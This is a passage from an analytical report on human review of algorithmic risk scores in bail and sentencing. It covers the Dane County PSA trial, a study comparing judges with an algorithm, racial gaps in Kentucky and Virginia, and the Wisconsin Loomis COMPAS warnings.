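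The researchers argue that any such bias would hide part of the benefit, because officers presumably gave stricter supervision to people they thought more likely to reoffend. Their data give some reason to doubt this. The people under stricter supervision had more violent convictions, but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes. Such people often have fewer new arrests whatever their supervision. The estimated benefit also fell from 7.4 points before any adjustment to 5.2 after the fullest one, which is consistent with some of it coming from which people the officers chose. Powell works for the state agency that supervises these parolees, so an independent replication would be useful.

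Even if the whole effect is real, it doesn't prove that officers found errors in the score. Closer supervision might reduce arrests among almost anyone near the cut-offs, in which case officers could have picked people at random and had similar success. To show that officers chose well, a researcher would have to find that the people they picked benefited more than others with the same score would have.

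### How well the bail findings hold up

The bail study is stronger because it accounts more carefully for the reviewers' choices, but it is also open to several objections. One is that judges may weigh harms differently than the study does. For example, a judge who accepts more missed court dates to prevent violence might look unskilled when the study counts both equally. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and got similar results each time. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

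Judges might also show mercy to certain defendants, even though this city's law does not allow it. The researchers therefore looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This answers the objection well, because a judge who favored young people would still have to decide which of them to release. But it can't rule out mercy for reasons missing from the data, such as a defendant's small children. The researchers accept that a judge who showed this kind of mercy might predict well, but say the judge would still be doing worse than the algorithm at the job the law sets.

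The use of arrests to measure crime is harder to defend. Police miss many crimes and arrest some people who have done nothing wrong. If they patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, an algorithm built on arrest records may predict arrests there very well, and a judge who rightly discounted those arrests would look inaccurate. The results were similar for missed court dates, which don't depend on where police patrol, so biased arrest data probably don't explain the whole finding. But the study still can't show which judges were best at preventing crimes that never led to an arrest.

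The estimates for jailed defendants seem solid enough to support the main result. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, then tested both the best and the worst assumptions about everyone that judge had jailed. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The evidence that most judges do worse than a lottery is much weaker than the evidence that they do worse than a good score. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone. Among the defendants judges released, the rate was 15.9%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, little more than half the rate among those released. That is possible, since the jailed group includes people who couldn't pay their bail. But the 14.7% estimate has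 a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and judges would on average have done better than the lottery.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside this one city. Its judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes and which prosecutors almost never attended. Reviewers who learn so little beyond the report have few opportunities to improve on a score. The tool was also fairly good, because the city had built it from local cases and updated it several times, so it probably left fewer errors to find than a weak tool like Virginia's sentencing score would. The New York research makes it more likely that judges elsewhere also predict poorly, but it doesn't show that they would do worse than a score they were reviewing. A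 judge who hears from both lawyers and has a poor tool might well improve on it.

ΔM holds the release rate fixed, so it also ignores a judge's decision about how many people to release. A judge who jailed half of all defendants, strictly in order of their scores, would have a ΔM of zero and count as no worse than the algorithm. In Kentucky, where overrides mostly meant setting money bail, ΔM would miss much of the overrides' effect. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges and the tool released almost the same share of people overall, individual judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to more than 95%. Misconduct was no lower among people released by the stricter judges than among those released by lenient ones, so the extra detention had little visible benefit.

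## Does giving judges a score improve their decisions?

In the first randomized field trial of a pretrial risk score, judges who saw the score followed its advice slightly more often, but their decisions were not detectably more accurate. The trial also suggests that the tool on its own would have set more needless bail than the judges did. By contrast, most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm. Both findings can be true because the two studies compared judges with algorithms in different ways.

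### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who have been arrested go before a commissioner, a judicial officer whom most researchers call a judge. The judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, the county's name for release on recognizance. In 2017 the county agreed to introduce the PSA as an experiment run by the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how cases were assigned. A clerk numbered them in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout for even-numbered cases only. The printout gave the PSA scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history on which they were based. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

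In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defense lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the person's record. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), states that the lawyers also had the PSA in the even-numbered cases. Any effect of the score therefore includes the effect of how the lawyers used it.

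PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which the defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one over an alleged attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defense for a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant release.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The two main academic analyses use interim data from the first year of cases, with 12 months of follow-up for each. They include only each person's first case, which leaves 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The researchers tracked missed court dates, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity.

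The county began giving judges the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody on January 3, 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). It did not wait for the research team's interim report, which came out that August.

### How often the score changed a decision

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) compares the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both groups. The table below rearranges the paper's counts.

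| PSA recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing the PSA | Judge set cash bail after seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges who saw the PSA set bail less often when it recommended release and more often when it recommended bail. The two shifts canceled out, so Imai and colleagues found almost no effect on the overall use of bail.

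Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases where they had not seen it and 75.5% of cases where they had. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the PSA, but judges would have agreed with it that often without seeing it. If seeing the recommendation never led a judge to decide against it, it changed about six decisions in every 100.

The full trial shows the same modest shift in judges' decisions. Griffin and colleagues report that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of that difference was matched by an increase in bail of $500 or less.

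### Counting errors that nobody can see

A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new offense. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Only false negatives appear in the records, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

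Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by measuring only the difference between the groups. Case numbers are arbitrary, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people receives either a signature bond, which is a correct decision that the records show, or cash bail, which is a hidden false positive. If one share goes up, the other must go down by the same amount:

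change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds).

Imai and colleagues' counts for new criminal activity show how this works.

| Decision and outcome | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new criminal activity (false negative) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
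| Cash bail, needless (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

Total errors fell by just under 2 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. The same calculation for missed court dates and violence gives small increases in errors. After adjusting for differences between defendants, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors for any of the three outcomes. Seeing the PSA also did not make judges better at choosing which recommendations to override.

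The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This is not strictly true, because the man in the PBS Wisconsin story heard the official credit the PSA, but hearing this seems unlikely to affect whether he came back to court.

A more serious concern is that the trial may understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues say "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA. After months of reading PSA printouts, a judge might start to weigh age and old missed court dates as the PSA does, even in cases without it. Imai and colleagues checked whether decisions changed after a day with many PSA cases and found no sign that they did. But their test could reliably detect only large effects and was not designed to detect gradual learning.

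### How small an improvement could the trial have detected?

A rough calculation from the counts above gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way for total errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, and their adjustments should narrow that margin somewhat. But the PSA changed only about six decisions in 100. Even if all six changes had corrected mistakes, errors would have fallen by about 6 points, and the trial might not have detected a drop that small.

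A more plausible benefit would be four corrections and two new mistakes, a net gain of 2 points. Even the full trial, with about two and a half times as many cases, would probably be too small to detect that gain. The interim data rule out a large improvement, mainly because judges rarely changed their decisions.

Griffin and colleagues found no effect on what happened to defendants either. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violence, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

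They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that the bail decision had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would behave the same either way, so even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much misconduct through the bail decision.

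### The PSA without a judge

Judges decided every case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if the PSA had decided instead. Replacing the judge with the PSA can change the outcome only when they disagree, which leaves two groups of cases among the 943 in which the judge had not seen the score.

In 195 of these cases, the judge granted a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records include how these people behaved. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, so the records don't include how these people would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results the PSA could have had.

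Suppose that 60 of the 195 went on to commit a new offense. Following the PSA would have meant correctly setting bail for those 60 and needlessly setting it for the other 135. In the best case for the PSA, none of the 89 people in the second group would have committed a new offense, and following it would have spared them all needless bail. It would still have produced 46 more false positives than the judge's decisions (135 minus 89). Depending on how many of the 89 would have offended, the PSA's total errors could range from 14 fewer than the judge's to 164 more, so nobody could say which was more accurate overall.

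The answer is clearer for violence because so few people commit it. If 10 of the 195 people committed violence, the PSA would have correctly set bail for those 10 and needlessly set it for the other 185. Even in the PSA's best case, it would have made 86 more errors than the judge.

The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges for all three outcomes, and significantly more total errors for violence. There was no clear difference in false negatives. Llama 3, an open-weight language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts and asked to choose between bail and release. That result is weak evidence about newer models or a model trained on local outcomes.

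How much this counts against the PSA depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge was clearly better than the PSA on missed court dates if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, and on violence if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offense. Many people would say that a violent offense is more than three times as bad as needless bail, and on that view it is unclear whether the judge or the PSA did better on violence. But the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

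They also looked at when judges should receive the PSA. For predicting new criminal activity, the best rule they found was to provide it only when both numerical scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on. That rule would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Evidence from beyond Dane County

Older studies are more encouraging but less reliable. In a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85), according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who describe the reductions as small. If the tools had caused these reductions, though, they would not be small. At an odds ratio of 0.63, a court that jailed 40% of defendants would jail about 30% after adopting a tool.

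But Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the evidence as weak. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, as Kentucky did in 2011, so a simple comparison of the years before and after cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they also reported a shortage of good studies.

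Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This seems right for American judges. In Dane County, judges rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations they saw. The conclusion is less certain for other officials, such as the Spanish police officers who rarely overrule VioGén.

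### Why the judges beat the tool here but not elsewhere

The most important difference between the Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies is how the researchers treated the release rate. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people as the judge did. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges with the PSA's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in only about 25%.

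Most defendants stay out of trouble, so a harsher rule tends to make more mistakes if all mistakes count equally. Suppose that 25% of defendants would commit a new offense, and a court picks people for bail at random. The court makes about 43 errors per 100 cases if it sets bail for 36 people, and about 38 if it sets bail for 25. A more lenient judge could therefore make fewer errors than the PSA's recommendations without being any good at predicting who would reoffend.

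A judge could rank defendants less accurately than the tool and still make fewer errors. In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new offense.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, with a harsh cut-off | 36 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Tool, with a cut-off that matches the judge's bail rate | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

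Researchers would find that this judge made slightly fewer errors than the tool if they used the Dane County method, but did worse if they used the mid-Atlantic method, with misconduct among released defendants at 23% instead of 20%. Both findings would be correct, but Dane County could have changed the first just by rewriting its table of recommendations.

The tools also differed. The PSA is a national tool that seems to have ranked Dane County's defendants inaccurately, so it probably left more errors for a judge to catch than the mid-Atlantic city's locally built score did.

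Judges in Dane County may also have had more private information than the mid-Atlantic judges, because they heard from lawyers for both sides. Nobody has tested whether this helped them, though.

The number of judges also matters. A small minority of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the algorithm, and if Dane County's results come from only one judge or a few, those judges may have been unusually good. The trial has many cases but can't show how much judges vary.

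Finally, the studies define success differently. The mid-Atlantic study compares release with detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if bail would not have stopped them. They acknowledge this limitation, which is large if bail changes the behavior of only 5% of people, because much of the bail counted as correct would then have prevented no misbehavior.

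The difference in release rates is enough to explain why the two findings differ. Dane County's judges may also have been unusually skilled, but comparing them with a harsher tool can't establish that. The mid-Atlantic study is better evidence on whether judges can identify the riskier defendants, while the Dane County trial better shows what happens when a court gives its judges a score.

### The trial tested the score, not the review

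A judge decided every case in Dane County, with or without the PSA, so the null result is about the benefit of giving judges a score. A law requiring human review is meant to add a person to an algorithm already in use. Its benefit is the difference between decisions made by a person with the score and decisions made by the score alone.

These two comparisons can give opposite results. In a laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but still significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

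In Dane County, judges who had seen the PSA and judges who had not both departed from many harsh recommendations and, as far as the data can show, spared a good number of people needless bail. The null result is therefore not evidence that review is useless. The judges' decisions support review as a safeguard against a badly set cut-off, although the county might have prevented much of the same harm by recommending bail less often.

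The lack of change in misconduct is even weaker evidence about the quality of review. If bail rarely affects behavior, careful and careless reviewers will see almost the same number of missed court dates and new offenses. A careful reviewer could mainly prevent harm to defendants who would otherwise be jailed because they couldn't pay bail.

A court could directly test the effect of mandatory review only by letting the recommendation take effect without a judge in a random share of cases. That would be hard to defend when the recommendation is to jail someone, but easier when it is to release them. Kentucky's automatic release program did remove the judge from some low-level cases, though not at random.

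## Do judges depart from the scores differently for different groups?

Kentucky's 2011 release recommendation helped white defendants almost twice as much as Black defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, apparently regardless of the defendant's race. Some Virginia courts, by contrast, seem to have treated Black and white defendants differently even when they had the same score. A law that only forbids reviewers from discriminating would therefore not address most of the difference in Kentucky.

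### Kentucky's racial gap

Albright examined race in a March 2024 draft of the research on Kentucky's bail decisions. About 84% of the cases involved white defendants and 16% Black defendants. In June 2011, the law began recommending lenient bail (release without money bail) for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before then, judges gave it to about 30% of these defendants in each racial group. Afterward, white defendants with these scores were 10 percentage points more likely to get it than Black defendants. Among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, there was no consistent racial gap in either period.

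Albright repeated the main analysis separately for each race, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference is about 8 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points.

Differences in scores don't explain the gap in bail decisions, because white defendants were consistently more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with exactly the same score. Before June 2011, however, the rates for the two groups had often overlapped, and at a few scores Black defendants had been more likely to get lenient bail. Black defendants did have higher scores, averaging 6.4 against 5.3 for white defendants, mainly because more of them had missed court before or had earlier convictions for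 felonies or violent crimes.

Albright also calculated what would have happened if every low- or moderate-risk defendant had received lenient bail and no high-risk defendant had.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail with full adherence | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| Lenient bail in practice, after June 2011 | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

Black defendants were more likely to score above the cut-off, but this accounts for only about one point of the 9.3-point gap. That estimate assumes judges gave lenient bail to 16% of high-risk defendants of either race, which was the rate just above the cut-off. The rest of the gap arose among people for whom the law recommended lenient bail.

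Black defendants also gained from the recommendation, but by less. Repealing it would probably have closed most of the gap by making both groups worse off, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether the reform was worthwhile.

These racial results are provisional. The April 2025 version of Albright's article omits them and focuses on whether recommendations change decisions at all. Some other estimates also changed between the two versions. For example, the unadjusted effect of the recommendation at the cut-off fell from 7.6 points to 6.2. The exact racial figures therefore deserve less confidence than the main results, although omitting them does not amount to a retraction.

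### How two even-handed judges can create a gap

The obvious explanation is that judges were quicker to override the recommendation when the defendant was Black. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website, suggests that the algorithm may be correct and that judges introduce bias by overriding it. It proposes educating judges about the tools as one remedy.

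Albright tested this explanation by letting the response to the recommendation vary by judge in the statistical model, which then mostly compares Black and white defendants who had the same judge rather than defendants across the state. The racial difference shrank by 75%, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Letting the response vary by county gave similar results. So most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the two groups differently.

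A hypothetical state with two judges shows how this can happen. Each judge sees 1,000 low- and moderate-risk defendants, and neither considers race. Both give lenient bail to 30% of these defendants until the legislature recommends it for all of them. The judge in the North then follows the recommendation more often than the judge in the South.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
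|---|---|---|---|---|
| North judge | 800 | 200 | 30% | 50% |
| South judge | 200 | 800 | 30% | 35% |

Across the state, 470 of the 1,000 white defendants now get lenient bail (400 in the North and 70 in the South), compared with 380 of the 1,000 Black defendants (100 in the North and 280 in the South). The state's racial gap rose from zero to 9 points after the recommendation, although both judges treat Black and white defendants alike.

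The statewide figures would be the same if one judge heard all 2,000 cases and gave lenient bail to 47% of the white defendants and 38% of the Black defendants. The court could remedy that gap by, for instance, hiding defendants' race from the judge. Hiding race from the North and South judges would change nothing, because neither uses it. The gap they produce would close only if they responded to the recommendation in the same way.

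Kentucky's counties are less sharply divided than this. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in more than half of the counties, and more than 30% are Black in a handful. Albright looked at 114 judges who had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law took effect. A judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points weaker for every 10 points higher the Black share of the judge's defendants was. At that rate, a judge in a county where 35% of defendants are Black would respond about 12 points less than a judge in a county where 5% are. The average effect of the recommendation was about 15 points.

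According to Albright, Stevenson's earlier research on the same reform also found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient about pretrial release after the law took effect. Once Stevenson allowed each circuit court to change in its own way, no change in racial disparities remained. The two researchers used different methods and outcomes, which makes the result more convincing. But they studied the same reform in the same state, so the pattern may not hold in other states.

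### Why judges in more diverse counties responded less

Racial bias can still cause a gap between counties. The South judge might distrust the recommendation because most local defendants are Black, and so keep setting money bail for nearly everyone, including white defendants. A comparison of Black and white defendants in that courtroom would show equal treatment, even though race was the reason for the harshness.

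Albright suggests a political explanation. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a recommendation may protect them less from criticism in more racially diverse counties. This would fit a 2021 study by Feigenberg and Miller, cited by Albright, which found that punishment in Southern state courts was most severe where about 40% of defendants were Black. Davenport's *Discriminatory Discretion* (2023), a working paper on pretrial algorithms that Albright also cites, offers a related theory that an algorithm influences decisions by affecting decision-makers' concern about their image.

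Other explanations would be less troubling. Judges in counties with more Black defendants might have more experience, and experienced judges might be less willing to change their habits. Or they might have seen more misconduct by people they released, and so expect worse consequences for themselves if they release someone. To test these explanations, Albright collected the race, gender and experience of 94 of the judges, details of their 2010 elections, and misconduct rates among the people whose bail they had set before the reform. Albright also included the population and crime rate of each judge's main county.

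None of this information explained much of the relationship between race and responsiveness. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural, defined as having fewer than 50,000 people. City and rural judges may differ in many ways that have nothing to do with defendants' race, and 94 judges are too few to settle the question.

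The remaining 2-point difference within judges' own caseloads is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, but it could also be real. Kentucky's procedure may have given judges less opportunity than usual to treat people differently by race, because they never saw the defendant and pretrial officers did not mention race in the sample calls that Albright heard. A judge could still guess a defendant's race from a name and county, or read it on the court forms, which listed race at the time but no longer do.

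### Different treatment at the same score

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the state's risk score for nonviolent offenders changed racial disparities in sentencing overall. Black defendants had substantially higher scores than white defendants, but judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had the score, which is one likely reason the study found no change. The estimate is not precise enough to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

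The statewide average also includes many judges who hardly used the score. Stevenson and Doleac therefore repeated their comparison around the diversion cut-off for each judge and picked out the group whose leniency increased most in response to a low-risk label. Among these judges, racial disparities grew after courts adopted the score.

Part of the increase came from the scores, because judges who follow a score more closely will be harsher toward a group with higher scores. The rest came from the discretion of judges, who in these courts were more likely to be lenient toward a white defendant with a high score than toward a Black defendant with the same score.

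This is the most direct evidence in either state of different treatment at the same score, but it comes from one subgroup of courts in a 2019 draft. The abstract of Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 article mentions the score's effect on young people but not on racial groups. Two people with the same score can also differ in ways that matter legally, such as how serious the offense was. Some of the difference in treatment may also come from prosecutors' plea agreements.

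An experiment can avoid these problems by changing only one fact about a case. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2019) used invented cases to study the sentencing of poor defendants. Albright cites it as evidence that people may respond to an algorithm differently depending on a defendant's socioeconomic status. If so, in a court where Black defendants were poorer on average, a judge could widen a racial gap without considering race. But a judge who reads an invented case has no voters to worry about and knows that nobody will go to jail, so such an experiment can show that this response is possible, though not how large it is in court.

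Discretion can also make decisions fairer. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 10% of judges made both fairer and more accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Abolishing overrides to prevent discrimination would eliminate these judges' corrections as well as other judges' mistakes. A city couldn't easily allow only the better judges to override the algorithm, because nobody can reliably identify them.

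### When following the score widens the gap

In Kentucky, judges could have reduced the racial gap by following the recommendations more closely, and RAND's study of release recommendations also found smaller disparities where adherence was higher. In Virginia, however, the gap grew in the courts that relied most on the score. The number of people of each race on either side of the cut-off can explain both results.

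Kentucky's cut-off was so high that the legislature recommended lenient bail for more than nine in ten defendants of both races, so full adherence would have left a gap of only 3.3 points. White defendants were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to be in the low-risk category. If the legislature had recommended lenient bail only for that category, full adherence would have produced a 10-point gap with the same scores and defendants, slightly larger than the gap judges actually created.

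Virginia was closer to this second situation. Its commission wanted to divert only a quarter of nonviolent offenders, and Black defendants were more likely to have scores too high to qualify. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, racial disparities rose slightly in some versions of the calculation, though not reliably.

A legislature therefore can't assume that racial disparities will shrink if judges follow the recommendations more closely. It has to calculate the disparity that its own cut-off would produce if every judge followed it. A court could do this from past scores before any judge sees the new recommendation.

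### Is the score itself biased?

The comparisons so far have treated two people with the same score as equally risky, but they may not be. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull propose a stricter test in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. Under this test, a tool may be discriminatory if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct.

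Arnold and colleagues estimated that a machine learning algorithm in New York City recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This accounted for 77% of the total racial gap of just over 10 points in the algorithm's recommendations, and the other 2 points or so reflected a difference in risk. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, had a similar bias. The researchers built both models for the study, so the figures don't measure the bias of any score that judges were using.

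The machine learning algorithm's training data did not include race or ethnicity. An algorithm can still discriminate if it relies on facts that are more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who would behave the same way. Criminal records are a likely example because, as Stevenson and Doleac point out, a count of earlier convictions may reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as it reflects crime.

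If a score is biased in this way, a judge who treats people with the same score alike will pass the bias on. Imagine 100 white and 100 Black defendants, all of whom would stay out of trouble if released. A tool recommends release for 80 of the white defendants and 72 of the Black defendants. A judge who follows every recommendation needlessly jails 20 white people and 28 Black people.

A second judge notices that some of the Black defendants have records that overstate their risk, and releases eight of the 28. This judge jails 20 people from each group, which is a fairer outcome than the first judge's. But the court's records show that the second judge overrode 29% of the detention recommendations for Black defendants and none of those for white defendants. That is a disparate deviation, and an auditor who looked only at overrides might accuse this judge of favoritism and praise the first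 for consistency.

In Kentucky, judges deviated in the opposite direction, giving Black defendants lenient bail 9.3 points less often than white defendants with the same score. This gap would be even harder to justify if the score overstated Black defendants' risk, because they would then be safer on average than the white defendants they were compared with. If the score understated their risk, some of the gap could be defensible. Albright's comparison of people with equal scores doesn't show which is true.

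A legislature also cannot count on human reviewers to remove a score's bias, because they may share it. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied the same standard to New York City's judges. The judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and this disparate impact accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates. The paper found evidence that racial bias was one cause of the disparate impact. The rest of the gap reflected differences in risk.

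### What each problem would require of a law

A racial gap in outcomes can come from a biased score, from biased overrides, or from some courts adopting the recommendations more often than others. Each cause requires a different comparison and a different legal duty.

| Source of the gap | Comparison that would reveal it | What a law would have to require |
|---|---|---|
| Biased score | Recommendations for people of different races who would behave alike if released | Tests of the tool before and during its use |
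| Biased overrides | Decisions by the same judge about people with the same score | Records of the score, the decision, the judge and the defendant's race in every case |
| Uneven adoption | Adherence rates in different courts | Published rates for each court, and a duty to explain or reduce large differences |

Reviewers can't be responsible for testing the score. A judge who sees one file at a time can't tell that a tool recommends release for 80 out of 100 harmless white defendants and 72 out of 100 harmless Black ones. Somebody has to study thousands of cases, including what happened to the people judges released. This is much easier if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, because researchers can then use lenient judges' cases to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. A law that only kept race out of the tool's inputs would not have prevented the bias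 in New York.

To detect biased overrides, a court has to record race, but it can still hide race from the judge by keeping it in a database and off the form that the judge sees. Even with good records, a court often won't be able to test a single judge for bias. In a county where 5% of defendants are Black, a judge who decides 200 cases will see about ten Black defendants, far too few to tell a pattern from chance. Auditors would have to pool many judges' cases while comparing each judge's decisions only with that judge's other decisions.

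The records also need to start before the case reaches the judge. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes pretrial officers who override the tool's recommendations for personal, professional and organizational reasons. If an officer changes a recommendation and the court keeps only the new version, an auditor would mistake the officer's recommendation for the tool's and conclude that a judge who followed it had followed the tool.

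Uneven adoption is the hardest problem to address through rules about individual reviewers, because it can occur even when every reviewer follows them. The South judge in the example has full authority, considers every file and treats Black and white defendants alike. This judge also departs from the recommendation more often than the North judge, and so would more easily satisfy Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the system's output. A regulator who inspected the two courtrooms separately would find nothing wrong in either, because the gap appears only when someone combines their figures.

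A state could narrow such a gap by taking some decisions away from judges, as Kentucky later did with automatic release for low-level offenses, or by requiring judges to explain why they follow the scores far less often than the state average. But a duty to reduce differences between courts needs to specify whether judges should become more lenient or stricter. If the North judge went back to giving lenient bail to 35% of defendants, the two courts would match and the racial gap would disappear, but 150 more people would have to pay for their release or stay in jail.

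## Do warnings, written reasons and public scrutiny improve review?

Lawmakers and courts have tried several ways to make judges use risk scores more carefully, with little evidence of success. In experiments, warnings did not help people spot wrong predictions. Elections made judges follow harsh recommendations more often, with little effect on misconduct. Written reasons are more promising because a higher court can check them, but if judges must explain only their departures from the tool, agreeing with it becomes easier.

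### The Wisconsin warning

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk. He scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

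The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret, that the score judged him by the behavior of a group, and that it took account of his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS without violating due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but may not use it to determine whether to incarcerate someone or for how long. The score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community,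 and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

The court ordered that any sentencing report with a COMPAS score list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
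- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

These cautions give a judge reasons to distrust a score but no way to correct it. If COMPAS rates a Black defendant 8 out of 10, the third caution suggests that the true risk may be lower, but the judge can't tell whether a fairer score would be 7 or 4.

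The limits are also hard to apply. A judge who concludes that someone can't be supervised safely in the community has usually decided on prison. The court allowed judges to use scores to help divert low-risk people from prison, which is also a decision about incarceration.

Judges can easily satisfy the duty to give independent reasons because those reasons often overlap with the score. The COMPAS report listed Loomis's 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge then cited his history under supervision as a separate ground for refusing probation.

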